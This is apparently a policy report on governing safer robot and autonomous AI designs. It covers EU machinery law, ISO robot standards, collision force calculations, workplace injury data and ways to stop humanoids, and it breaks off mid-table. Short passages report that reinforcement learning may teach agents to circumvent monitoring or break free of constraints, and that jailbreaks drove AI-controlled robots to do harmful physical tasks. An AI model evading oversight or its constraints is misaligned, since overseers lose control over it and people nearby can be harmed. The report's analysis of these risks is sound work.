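# Regulating safe robots and highly autonomous AI: how a move to safer designs could be governed

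## What counts as a safer design, and what can a regulator do about it?

Laws, technical standards and official procedures govern which robots and AI systems companies may sell, and on what conditions. Most rules for machines are based on the assumption that a maker fixes a machine's behaviour before selling it. That assumption fits two newer kinds of product badly. Many robots now move under a learned controller, which is software that turns sensor readings into movements. Engineers train this software on data instead of writing it rule by rule. Companies also sell highly autonomous AI models, which are general-purpose models that can plan and carry out long tasks with little or no human approval of each step. Engineers keep proposing safer designs for both. To get makers and users to adopt them, a regulator has to decide what "safer" means and which legal tools could work.

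### A robot behind a wall

Digit is a two-legged robot that the Oregon company Agility Robotics builds for warehouses and factories. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling Humanoid Robot Intelligence for Enterprise Applications*, Agility refines Digit's learned controller through millions of parallel practice runs in simulation, then tests it in a second simulator to find errors that the first did not reveal. Digit is also a balancing robot, meaning it needs continuous powered control to stay upright.

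Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company tried to make its Digit robot safe. The third generation at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but this created a new danger because the robot fell when communication failed. A later version had an onboard safety computer that could step in if the main control system made a bad decision. Engineers call this a runtime guard, a separate, simpler system that monitors a controller and overrides it before it crosses a set safety limit. Agility still did not think this was enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it has deployed works in a workcell, an area enclosed by physical barriers.

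In September 2026 the company unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without the barriers. When sensors and AI software detect a person nearby, the robot stops or sits down, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). It uses lights and sounds to signal that it is about to move.

Digit 5 is probably a safer design than an older Digit when only the robots are compared, but a robot with better safety equipment can end up in a more dangerous job. An older Digit behind a wall can hardly hurt anyone on the other side, while Digit 5 in an open aisle depends on its software to detect everyone who walks past. The law defines risk as a combination of how likely an injury is and how bad it would be, and both depend on where the robot works.

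### Remove the hazard, then guard, then warn

Machine safety law ranks the ways of reducing risk. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in early 2027, requires manufacturers to follow three steps in order. They must first eliminate hazards or, failing that, minimise risks through the design itself. They must then take protective measures against the risks they cannot eliminate. Finally, they must inform users of the remaining risks and any need for training or protective equipment. The first step is called inherently safe design. It removes or reduces the hazard itself, whereas a guard or a warning leaves it in place.

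The reason for the order lies in how accidents happen. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) restates the account given in ISO 12100, the general international standard on machine safety. A hazard, such as a hot surface, becomes a hazardous situation when a person is within reach of it, and that situation may then lead to harm. Removing the hot surface prevents this harm without relying on anything else to work. A guard protects people only while it functions, and a warning protects only those who read it, believe it and have time to act on it.

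For a warehouse robot, using a wheeled base is an example of designing the hazard out, since legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels, according to Claims Journal. The workcell and onboard safety computer are protective measures, while the lights, sounds and staff training are warnings. By this ranking, Digit 5 mostly improves the protective measures. A Digit on wheels would be closer to an inherently safe design, but it would lose whatever advantages legs provide.

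The same ranking roughly applies to AI models. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) mentions the most thorough way of designing the hazard out, which is to build AI without the capacity for independent, general-purpose action and use it only as a source of knowledge. A more modest version is to withhold tools, since a model with no access to a payment system cannot pay anyone. A monitor that blocks certain actions, or a person who must approve them, is a guard. Documentation that tells customers where the model is known to fail is a warning. The ranking fits AI models less well than machines because the danger in a general-purpose model depends on what somebody connects it to, whereas a hot surface has a fixed place on the machine. The ability that creates the danger is also often the one customers pay for.

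Guards are also less dependable here. The Machinery Regulation requires that a guard create no additional hazard, which Agility's external controller would have struggled to satisfy. It also requires that a guard not be easy to bypass. A saw cannot bypass its own guard, but Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, may teach AI agents to circumvent monitoring. If they are right, the case for putting design before guards is stronger for AI models than for most machinery.

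### What autonomy means

In robotics, autonomy has usually meant the ability to run for a long time without a human operator. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, adapt the idea to AI agents, which are software systems that are built around one or more AI models and act in an environment. They define an agent's autonomy as how far its developer designed it to operate without the user's involvement. This definition doesn't depend on ability, so a very able agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs unsupervised all day.

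Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, the freedom to decide what to aim at, from solution autonomy, the freedom to decide how to achieve it. In their account, the human user of an AI agent sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. If a user asks an agent to buy a spare part by Friday, for example, the agent chooses which suppliers to contact, what software to use and whether to enlist other AI systems, and may also make the payment. Highly autonomous AI models have wide solution autonomy. But the two kinds of autonomy overlap, because an agent carrying out a long task sets itself smaller goals along the way. One of the risks Reed and colleagues list is that an agent breaks free of constraints because they hinder the goal it was given. A rule that humans must set the goal would therefore leave much of the danger in place.

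Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone has permitted it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, scores capability and permitted autonomy on separate scales. The organisation chooses a level of autonomy no higher than the system's capability, based on the risk and on whether anyone could undo a mistake. Changes that a coding agent saves to a version-controlled archive can be reversed, but commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant often cannot. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility depends on the action itself, so human approval does not change it.

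Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in practice than in theory. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, so a regulator who wanted to limit autonomy today would mainly have measurements of capability to work with.

### How robots and AI models compare

Robots and highly autonomous AI are merging. The Warsaw company Nomagic runs its robots in customers' warehouses with a vision-language-action model, which processes images and plain-language instructions and controls the robot's actions. The company says this roughly halved the rate at which its robots stall and need human help (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Such robots can inherit the faults of language models. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which attackers used jailbreaks, inputs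 that get a model to ignore its safety limits, to make AI-controlled robots perform harmful physical tasks.

*From bits to atoms* (2026) traces how the safety problem in robotics widened. Engineers of industrial robots worried mainly about failing components. Robots that share a workspace with people added the danger of unsafe contact, and AI-driven robots added the danger of unsafe decisions in places that nobody mapped in advance. The earlier dangers remain, but a robot with sound parts and gentle arms can still decide to do the wrong thing, and its regulator then has the same problem as the regulator of an AI model. Responsibility is also scattered in both cases, because one company trains a model, another adapts it, a third uses it, and none of them sees the whole process.

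The most obvious difference is physical force. A robot can crush a hand directly, while a model without a body does damage through people or other systems. But a robot can directly affect only what its body can reach. A factory has to build each robot, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing, and every copy has the original's flaws. Reed and colleagues expect agents that share similar underlying models to settle on similar strategies without colluding, which could set off sudden herd movements in financial markets. A fleet of robots with one controller has the same weakness, but the number of robots limits its scale.

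Makers can update both robots and AI systems remotely, so a product in use may differ from the one an inspector examined a month earlier. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it for all users at once, but can't do this for copies it has let others download.

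Breadth of use may matter most for regulators. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that the rules for a robot depend on what it is for, with machinery law covering factory robots and medical-device law covering qualifying medical ones. The Machinery Regulation can therefore require that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within "its defined task and movement space". Nobody can draw that boundary for a model that both writes code and answers legal questions. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) think it reasonable to put an AI-assisted car brake through the same test as any other brake, but they see no equivalent for general-purpose models, whose uses vary too much for one test.

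### The regulator's instruments

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the point at which they intervene in a company's work. Prescriptive regulation, which the paper calls technology-based, tells the company what to build or do. For example, a rule might require every balancing robot to stand behind a barrier of a given height. To write such a rule, the regulator has to know which design works, and the companies must be similar enough, and the technology stable enough, for one design to suit them all.

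Performance-based regulation sets a required result and lets the company choose how to achieve it. For example, a rule might require that a robot never strike a person with more than a stated force. The regulator does not need to understand the engineering, but it must be able to measure the result or something closely tied to it. Such duties also leave less room for excuses about who or what made the decision. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority defended a discriminatory fraud-scoring system by arguing that no human had decided to discriminate, an argument the data protection authority rejected.

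Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for management-based regulation is strongest where companies differ widely and results are hard to measure. This approach requires each company to find its own hazards, plan how to control them and check that the plan works. For example, American meat inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture made meat and poultry processors identify the points where contamination could enter and set limits at each.

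Under this approach, the regulator has to recognise a good plan and notice when a company ignores it. Coglianese and Lazer model the company's choice. C is the cost of planning, and M is the company's gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. P1 is the expected penalty for having no plan, and P2 is the expected penalty for having one but not carrying it out. A company with a plan will carry it out if M > −P2, meaning that any net loss from doing so is smaller than the expected penalty for not doing so. It will draw up a plan if the expected value of M, less C, is greater than −P1. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals obliged companies to plan reductions but not to follow their plans, so P2 was zero and a company had reason to carry out only the measures that paid for themselves.

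Coglianese and Crum want management-based rules for AI because the technology is so varied and changes so fast. Their argument depends on companies knowing more about their own risks than the government does. Reed and colleagues give reasons to doubt that this is enough. A bank that uses an AI agent may know little about how the developer trained it, and the developer does not know what the bank will do with it. Worse, a company that monitors closely collects evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plead ignorance. These are problems with weak management rules more than with the whole approach, since a regulator can penalise the failure to monitor and can place duties on the developer as well as the user. But paperwork alone is still weak evidence that a company is managing its risks.

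Any of these standards needs a procedure to enforce it. Before sale there are several, and people often confuse them:

- **Approval** is a public authority's decision that a particular product may go on the market. The authority must be able to predict from tests and documents how the product will behave in use.
- **Certification** is a formal statement, often by a private body, that a product meets written requirements. Sale may or may not depend on it. Someone has to write the requirements, and the assessors must understand the technology. Perlo and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect this of existing consumer-safety laboratories, which test things like materials and locking mechanisms.
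- **Licensing** gives a company permission to carry on an activity, as when British law bars unauthorised firms from providing specified financial services. The regulator has to judge the company's competence and conduct, and can take the permission away.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) treats licensing and prior approval as the same thing. The difference matters for AI because a licensed developer could release a dozen updates under one permission, while a regulator that approves products might examine each update. Some regulators also ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

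Monitoring after sale depends on incident reports and on records that someone can interpret. The Machinery Regulation requires certain software-based safety systems to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but Perlo and colleagues find current rules vague about who should do the monitoring. A recall also requires knowing whether the fault lies in the design or in a single unit, and where all the other units are. When thousands of people have downloaded a model, no one knows where all the copies are.

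Liability makes whoever is legally responsible for harm pay for it. It requires the least work from a regulator in advance, since a court examines an accident after it has happened. The court still has to establish the cause, and often whether the defendant could have foreseen the danger and took proper precautions. If the system behaves unpredictably, the defendant can more easily dispute both points. Coglianese and Lazer say that liability alone is sometimes too weak to make companies act as society would want. Compensation is also a poor remedy for an irreversible disaster.

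### When the safer design already exists

Older robots can stay in use long after a better design arrives. When Agility unveiled Digit 5, the company was operating in nine customer facilities and had logged more than 65,000 hours with its robots. Those older machines lack the new model's sensors, but their barriers may protect workers well enough that customers see no reason to replace the machines. Rules that apply only before sale do not cover robots already in use, and lawmakers often exempt existing products from new requirements, a practice known as grandfathering.

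Agility's safer design does not bind its competitors. GXO Logistics, an Agility customer, has also agreed on a plan with the rival maker Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*). Agility had a commercial motive for its design. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said that a customer cannot put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. With AI models, the incentive can be the opposite. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that developers may be tempted to interrupt their systems less, and to spend less computing power on supervising them, to gain an advantage. The first company to build in more human approval could lose customers to one that does not.

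The tests are unfinished as well. Shortly before the launch, Agility wrote that experts were still drafting ISO 25785-1, the standard meant to cover industrial mobile robots that balance. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists certification procedures, safety test suites and standardised incident reporting among the things that AI-driven robots still need. Without an accepted test, a regulator can't check whether a robot meets a performance rule, and a prescriptive rule written now could fix an early attempt in law for years. A regulator could require better risk management now, but would only slowly learn from it which design is safer. The makers have much of the knowledge needed to write the test, and Agility is already helping to draft the standard that its own robots will have to meet.

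## How is a robot certified as safe today?

Industrial arms, unlike balancing robots, have had an international safety standard for years, so an ordinary arm shows most clearly what certification involves. Such an arm might have six joints and load metal parts into a milling machine while a worker brings new parts every few minutes.

In Europe, two companies usually share responsibility for such an arm. The maker sells it bare, and a second company, the system integrator, attaches a gripper and programs the arm for its job. EU law treats the bare arm as partly completed machinery and the arm with its gripper as the machine, as Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) explain in *New standards for industrial robots*. The standard, ISO 10218, is divided the same way, with Part 1 covering the arm and Part 2 the finished application. Only the finished machine gets a CE mark, which the manufacturer uses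 to indicate that a product meets EU requirements.

### From the hazard list to the CE mark

Both companies start by using the method in ISO 12100 to list the hazards of normal work, cleaning, repair and reasonably foreseeable misuse. Part 1 includes an annex of significant hazards they can use, according to the contents list of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The loading arm might hit the worker, crush a finger against the milling machine, or drop a part when the power fails.

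The engineers then estimate each risk and try to remove the hazard by changing the design. They could choose a lighter arm, round its edges, widen a gap that might trap a hand, or fit a gripper that stays closed without power.

Safety functions deal with much of the risk that remains. A safety function is something the control system does to reduce a risk, such as stopping the arm when someone crosses a light beam. The research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers describes the design process as a loop (IFA, 2017). Engineers specify each function, decide how reliable it must be, build it and calculate whether it is reliable enough. If not, they redesign it. Once it is reliable enough, they test whether it meets the specification, then return to the risk analysis to see whether the whole machine is safe enough.

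The last step is the paperwork. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the maker of the bare arm compiles a technical file and supplies assembly instructions and a "declaration of incorporation". The integrator compiles a file for the whole machine, carries out the conformity assessment (showing that the machine meets the law's requirements), signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The declaration of conformity makes the integrator legally responsible for the machine's compliance. Both companies must keep their files for at least ten years.

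Authorities can ask for the source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". A conventional stop routine fits this definition well, but the millions of numbers inside a learned controller do not.

### How often may a safety function fail?

Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions using the performance levels in another standard, ISO 13849-1, which run from a (lowest) to e (highest). To find the level a function needs, they answer three questions that IFA sets out. Would the injury be irreversible? Is the worker in the danger zone often (for example, more than once every fifteen minutes) or for long periods? Could the worker still avoid the accident, perhaps because the machine moves slowly?

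A finger crushed by the loading arm may never recover, and the worker comes close to the arm every few minutes. The answers lead to level d if the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull away, and to level e if it moves too fast.

A chart from Certifico gives the range of dangerous failures per hour for each level. A dangerous failure is one that prevents the safety function from working. The right-hand column gives examples from the 2025 edition of ISO 10218.

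| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Where the robot standard uses it |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Minimum for very weak robots (Class I) |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Emergency stop |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Protective stop, reduced speed |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |

At level d, a safety function fails dangerously once in about 114 to 1,140 years of continuous running. A fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so the function would fail dangerously between about one and nine times a year across the fleet. A failure can injure someone only if a person needs the protection before anyone notices the fault.

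Engineers can reach a higher level with longer-lasting components, automatic self-tests or a second channel that takes over when the first breaks. But safety controls reduce risk only if engineers defined the function correctly at the start, as IFA notes. A light beam placed too close to the arm could stop it too late, even with excellent electronics.

### What changed in 2025

The new edition of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025 after nearly eight years of work (The Robot Report, *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul*, 2025). The expert group had 160 members, most of them from industry (Machine Design, *Warning! Explicit Content*, 2025).

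The biggest change is to the safety functions. The 2011 edition broadly required level d for all of them, and a structure that keeps working after any single fault. Part 2 now lists almost every safety function a robot application might have and gives each a default level, as the consultancy IBF Solutions explains in *The new standards for industrial robots*. A designer can accept the default or justify a different level with a more thorough risk assessment. The default is d for the protective stop, which a sensor or gate triggers, but only c for the emergency stop. The lower level makes sense because an emergency stop depends on someone pressing a button, so it can only back up the automatic protection.

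The arm itself can now also reach level d without the single-fault structure that the old edition required, if its safety functions have fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. Ferraro and colleagues note that a simpler design, with one working channel and regular automatic tests, could then be enough. The revision gives designers more freedom, but makes certification depend more on the calculated failure rate.

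The standard also creates a class for very weak robots, called Class I. Their moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg, the tool point can't exceed 250 mm per second, and the arm can't press with more than 50 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 5 kg. These must be physical limits of the arm, so a strong robot limited only by software doesn't qualify. This comes close to inherently safe design, so the safety functions need only reach level b.

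That saving can create work for the integrator. Ferraro and colleagues give the example of a stop function that depends on both the robot, at level b, and its gripper, at level c. If the engineers know only the levels, not the exact failure rates, they can claim no more than b for the combination. An integrator with a riskier application would have to add an external safety function or find an arm with better built-in diagnostics. A robot weak enough for Class I can therefore still be a poor choice if its gripper holds a welding torch.

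The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect robot safety, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*. An intruder who can change a robot's speed limit can defeat a safety function without breaking any component, and failure rates don't account for such an attack.

Finally, the revision absorbs ISO/TS 15066, a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people. There are three main methods:

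- **Hand-guided control** lets a worker lead the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring** slows or stops the robot as a person approaches.
- **Power and force limiting** allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure.

Part 1 now refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade.

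On 7 September 2026 the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards under the Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces on 20 January 2027. A product that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. IBF Solutions says that a copyright problem from a European Court of Justice ruling had put the listing in doubt.

### How fast may a robot touch someone?

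Power and force limiting requires a way to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The usual model treats the body as a spring. When the robot hits someone, the energy of the collision compresses the spring until the robot and the body part move together. That energy is ½μv², where v is the robot's speed relative to the person and μ is the reduced mass, which combines the masses of the robot and the body part:

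μ = (robot mass × body mass) / (robot mass + body mass)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with a force F has stored an energy of F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within the limit:

v = F / √(μk)

Suppose the loading arm hits the worker's chest. Illustrative values are a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N per metre (25 N per millimetre), a body mass of 40 kg and a robot mass of 15 kg. The reduced mass is 15 × 40 / 55, or about 10.9 kg, and the speed limit is about 0.54 metres per second. The stiffness is within the range that Inmotion's *Cobot Safety* gives for ISO/TS 15066, from 10 N per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the skull. An integrator would have to take the exact values for each body region from the current standard.

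The robot mass in the formula is the effective mass at the point of contact, not the robot's listed weight, and it depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the impact. Hoffmann (2024), in *Humanoid robots*, derives it by requiring that the arm's kinetic energy be the same whether calculated from the joints or from the contact point.

Making the robot lighter raises the permitted speed less than one might expect. Doubling the effective mass to 30 kg lowers that speed only to about 0.43 metres per second, and even an extremely heavy robot could move at 0.28 metres per second, because the chest recoils. A worker with their back against a wall can't recoil, so the standard distinguishes a passing blow from clamping. The formula describes only the blow, and it ignores any further push from the motors.

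Pressure matters as well as force. A force of 280 N acting through an edge of half a square centimetre produces a pressure of 560 N per square centimetre. A Class I robot at its maximum force would produce 100 N per square centimetre through the same area. A speed that is acceptable for a padded forearm may therefore be far too high for a sharp workpiece. Integrators check real contacts with a measuring device. According to DGUV (2022), the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, they must convert the readings when the device's spring is stiffer or softer than the body part.

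The limits come from research on pain. German researchers first set values by analogy with existing limits for stress on the human body, according to the original DGUV recommendations. ISO/TS 15066 later drew on these recommendations, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. A University of Mainz study completed in 2014 then measured when pressure begins to hurt. Its apparatus pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 square centimetres with rounded edges against different parts of the body. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N, the Class I maximum, was below the pain threshold on every part of the body tested.

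Pain usually starts before injury, so a limit based on pain leaves some margin. The evidence is weaker for sudden blows, because ISO/TS 15066 used conservative estimates to derive limits for brief impacts, such as the 280 N in the example, from pressure limits. Slowly pressing a blunt object against a person also provides little evidence about the effects of a quick knock from a corner.

### When makers may assess themselves

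The Machinery Regulation sorts machines into three groups. If a type of machine is not listed in Annex I, the manufacturer does the assessment itself, through a procedure called internal production control. An ordinary loading arm is in this group, so its CE mark means that the integrator assessed its own work.

Machines in Part B of the annex present a serious inherent risk. Their makers may still assess these machines themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards or official specifications that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they must use a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated to assess products. Makers of Part A machines must always use one. When a maker uses a notified body, the body's identification number normally appears beside the CE mark, so buyers can see that an outside organisation was involved.

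Part A has only six categories, according to the European Parliament. Four are familiar hardware, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. The other two cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, whether a company sells it as a separate component or builds it into a machine.

The Regulation's criteria explain why these are on the strict list. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, it lacks harmonised standards or it is uncertain how to assess the risks of a new technology. Both are true of learned safety software. The maker of a light beam can calculate its failure rate from its components, but a network that recognises people can miss a worker who crouches in an unusual position or wears a reflective jacket, even when every component works, and there is no accepted failure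 rate for such errors.

It is less clear which software the rule covers, because the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) asks whether the phrase covers only systems that keep learning after sale, or also those that stay fixed after training. Most machine learning in use is fixed, so under the narrow reading a maker could avoid the notified body's assessment by freezing the network before sale. Freezing would stop the software from changing, but the network can still fail to detect the crouching worker.

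Under either reading, makers have a reason to keep learned software out of the safety function. The loading arm could use a neural network to find and grasp parts, while a laser scanner and a short conventional program stop it when anyone comes near. The integrator could then do the assessment alone. This is the runtime guard from Agility's story, and it also makes good engineering sense, because the network's mistakes matter less if a simple system can always stop the arm.

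But the incentive has two drawbacks. First, the outside assessor never examines the learned controller, even though its behaviour determines how often the guard has to intervene, and a guard that measures only speed and distance can't detect that the arm has picked up the wrong object. Second, the incentive discourages the use of learned software for the safety job, which it might do better. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) concludes from American accident reports that robots need collision avoidance that detects individual limbs and extremities. Trained vision systems are a natural way to find a hand among metal parts, but under the broad reading the law makes them the more expensive option, and the notified body would lack accepted tests for them.

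### The American route

The United States has no equivalent procedure for industrial arms. A maker can sell one without a declaration of conformity, a CE mark or an outside assessment. The national standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, which adopts the revised ISO 10218, is voluntary.

The standard gets its legal force indirectly, through the employer's legal duties. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. If a factory runs the loading arm without protection, an inspector can use the standard as evidence that the industry recognised the hazard and knew a practical way to reduce it. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also enforces binding general rules on guarding machines and cutting their power during maintenance.

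This puts the duty on the company that controls the workplace, which knows where people walk and who clears jams. But the employer can't redesign the robot arm, and it may learn of a design fault only after an accident. Makers still have reasons to follow the standard, since customers ask for it and injured workers may sue. However, US law has no equivalent of the notified-body rule, so it gives makers no comparable reason to keep machine learning out of a safety function. Companies that sell the same model on both continents will probably design it to meet the European rule.

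### How robots injure people

Robot-related deaths are rare in the American records. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 in 26 years. In 78% of cases a robot moving under its own power hit the victim, and 83% of cases involved robots fixed in place. At least 24 of the 41 people died during maintenance. Where the records described the maintenance, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

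A fence or light beam protects people outside the robot's area, but maintenance workers have to go in. Layne concludes that the most effective protection around traditional robots is to respect the guarded area and to shut off and lock the power during non-routine work. A certified design can make these steps easier, but it cannot ensure that a worker under pressure to restart the line takes them.

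Serious injuries follow a different pattern. Sanders and colleagues examined 77 robot accidents that employers reported to OSHA between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mainly amputated fingers and fractured heads and torsos, while mobile robots mainly broke legs and feet. The database of these reports covers only amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and excludes 22 of 54 states and territories, according to *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which uses the same database.

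Compensation claims also capture minor injuries. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved no more than a week off work. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of claims, and overexertion, including strains from lifting parts or loading the machine, caused another 21%. Falls, slips and trips made up only 11% of claims but 30% of the cost. In nearly a fifth of claims, the robot had no power at the time, so no safety function could have prevented the injury.

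Claims fell by 51% over the two decades, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better standards may have contributed. The data can't establish this. They include no reliable count of the workers exposed, so nobody can calculate an injury rate, and they leave out the many large employers that insure themselves. Claims could also have fallen because machines improved, fewer people worked near them or workers reported fewer of their injuries.

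The study also classes 76% of the claims as involving collaborative applications. This probably shows that people were working with the robot in some way, which is to be expected when a robot injures them. It is weak evidence that robots built to work beside people are especially dangerous, because the researchers inferred it from accident descriptions of one to three sentences and counted tasks such as welding and material handling as collaborative. In more than half of the claims, they couldn't tell whether the robot was in a cage.

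Even the number of deaths depends on what counts as a robot. Layne searched accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless" and thinks the search missed some cases. IndustryWeek's *Robot Safety* reports that researchers at the same federal institute had earlier counted at least 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, a shorter period.

These gaps matter for certification because the Machinery Regulation requires the European Commission to consider at least four years of accident data when it decides whether a type of machine belongs in Annex I. Records like the American ones would be little help in making that decision about learned controllers. The federal death records omit brand names, and Suresh and colleagues are still recommending that injury reports include the robot's model number. Without it, an investigator can't find out which software was controlling the robot.

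## What rules could fit humanoids and other balancing robots?

A factory arm stands on a fixed base, so an emergency stop can cut its power and lock its brakes to hold it in place. The same stop can make a balancing robot fall on the person who pressed the button. Rules for these robots need a different definition of a safe stop, and tests of whether a robot can stop that way.

### Why cutting the power is dangerous

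*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report for a study group of IEEE, an international association of engineers, describes how stopping a balancing robot can make it fall. Without power, the robot may slump to the floor. If its joints are locked instead, it can no longer make the constant small corrections that kept it upright, and it may topple in one piece. Engineers therefore have to assume that any locked pose is unstable.

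The report puts the average humanoid at 163 cm and 66 kg. A rough estimate treats such a robot as a rigid, uniform rod that pivots at its feet. The energy it loses in height becomes rotation, which gives the speed of its head at an angle θ from upright:

v = √(3gh(1 − cos θ))

Here h is the robot's height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The head is moving at about 2.5 metres per second when the robot has tilted by 30 degrees, and at about 6.9 metres per second when it reaches the floor. Both speeds are far above the 0.54 metres per second at which the loading arm in the earlier example could touch a worker's chest. A real robot bends as it falls, so the true figures would differ, but the gap is large.

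Falling also makes it harder to grade a stop in the usual way, by its dangerous failures per hour. Staying upright is part of a balancing robot's safety function, and the robot can fall on a wet floor or after a push even when every component works. Prather and Keller argue that a success rate describes this better than a failure rate per hour. The car industry already has a standard, ISO 21448, for dangers that arise without any malfunction.

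Most safety standards also require that a stop not create new hazards. A walking robot may have to take another step or swing an arm to stop without falling, and either movement could hit someone.

### Safer ways to stop

The study group suggests grading robots by what they do after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. At the lowest level, the robot simply loses power. At the second, it applies its brakes. At the third, it curls up to make itself smaller, and at the fourth, it checks its surroundings and moves to a safe position. At the highest level, the robot always holds itself so that if it suddenly collapsed, it would fall away from people.

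Agility's Digit 5 drops to its knees in a controlled crouch when a person comes round a corner, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*. A tester assessing this crouch would measure how long the robot takes to come to rest and how hard it lands, and check whether its final pose is stable without power. The tester would also have to interrupt the robot in mid-step, on a slope and with a heavy load, and cut the main power to see whether a reserve supply can finish the movement.

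Showing that the crouch is reliable takes many trials. If a robot completes n independent trials without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred successful crouches would support a failure rate below 1%, but supporting one below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000. The result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Prather and Keller acknowledge that nobody could write a test for every combination of task, floor and disturbance, and that good test results don't prove good performance at work.

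A supported stop uses an external support, such as an overhead gantry, to hold the robot up. The tester would measure how far the robot drops before the support catches it, how much it swings and whether the support can take the jolt with the heaviest permitted load. A supported stop could work well at a single workstation. It would be much less useful in a warehouse, because the robot could walk only where the gantry reached.

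Separation keeps people beyond the robot's reach, including its reach if it falls. Prather and Keller give the example of a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, adjusted for the direction and speed of its movement. The distance must also allow for the time the robot takes to stop. Suppose a person approaches a stationary robot at 1.6 metres per second, and the robot needs two seconds to detect them and kneel. The person covers 3.2 metres in that time, so a robot about 1.6 metres tall would have to begin responding when the person was about 4.8 metres away. If it needed only one second, 3.2 metres would be enough. A tester would therefore measure detection range, reaction time and how far the robot travels while stopping.

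A lighter, shorter or softer body reduces the harm if everything else fails. Under the rod model, a falling robot of mass m releases mgh/2 of energy, or about 530 joules for the average humanoid. A robot half as tall and half as heavy would release a quarter as much. Changing the body is the closest of the four approaches to inherently safe design, but a small robot can't do all the work of a large one. Nearly all the humanoids in the study group's survey had hard shells of metal, carbon fibre or plastic.

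For a softer body, the tester would measure the force and pressure of a blow from each part of the robot, and the load on someone trapped underneath. No accepted limits exist to compare these with. Existing contact limits come from work on robot arms and assume the person is deliberately working with the robot. Prather and Keller warn against applying them to bystanders without a separate risk assessment.

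### The gap between existing standards

Makers can't avoid the problem by choosing another published standard. *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, a notice from the British standards body BSI, describes the gap between the three main international standards. Prather and Keller also cite an American standard that comes closer to filling it.

| Standard | Written for | Problem for a balancing robot |
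|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Factory arms | Does not address the risks of moving around |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Excludes balancing robots |
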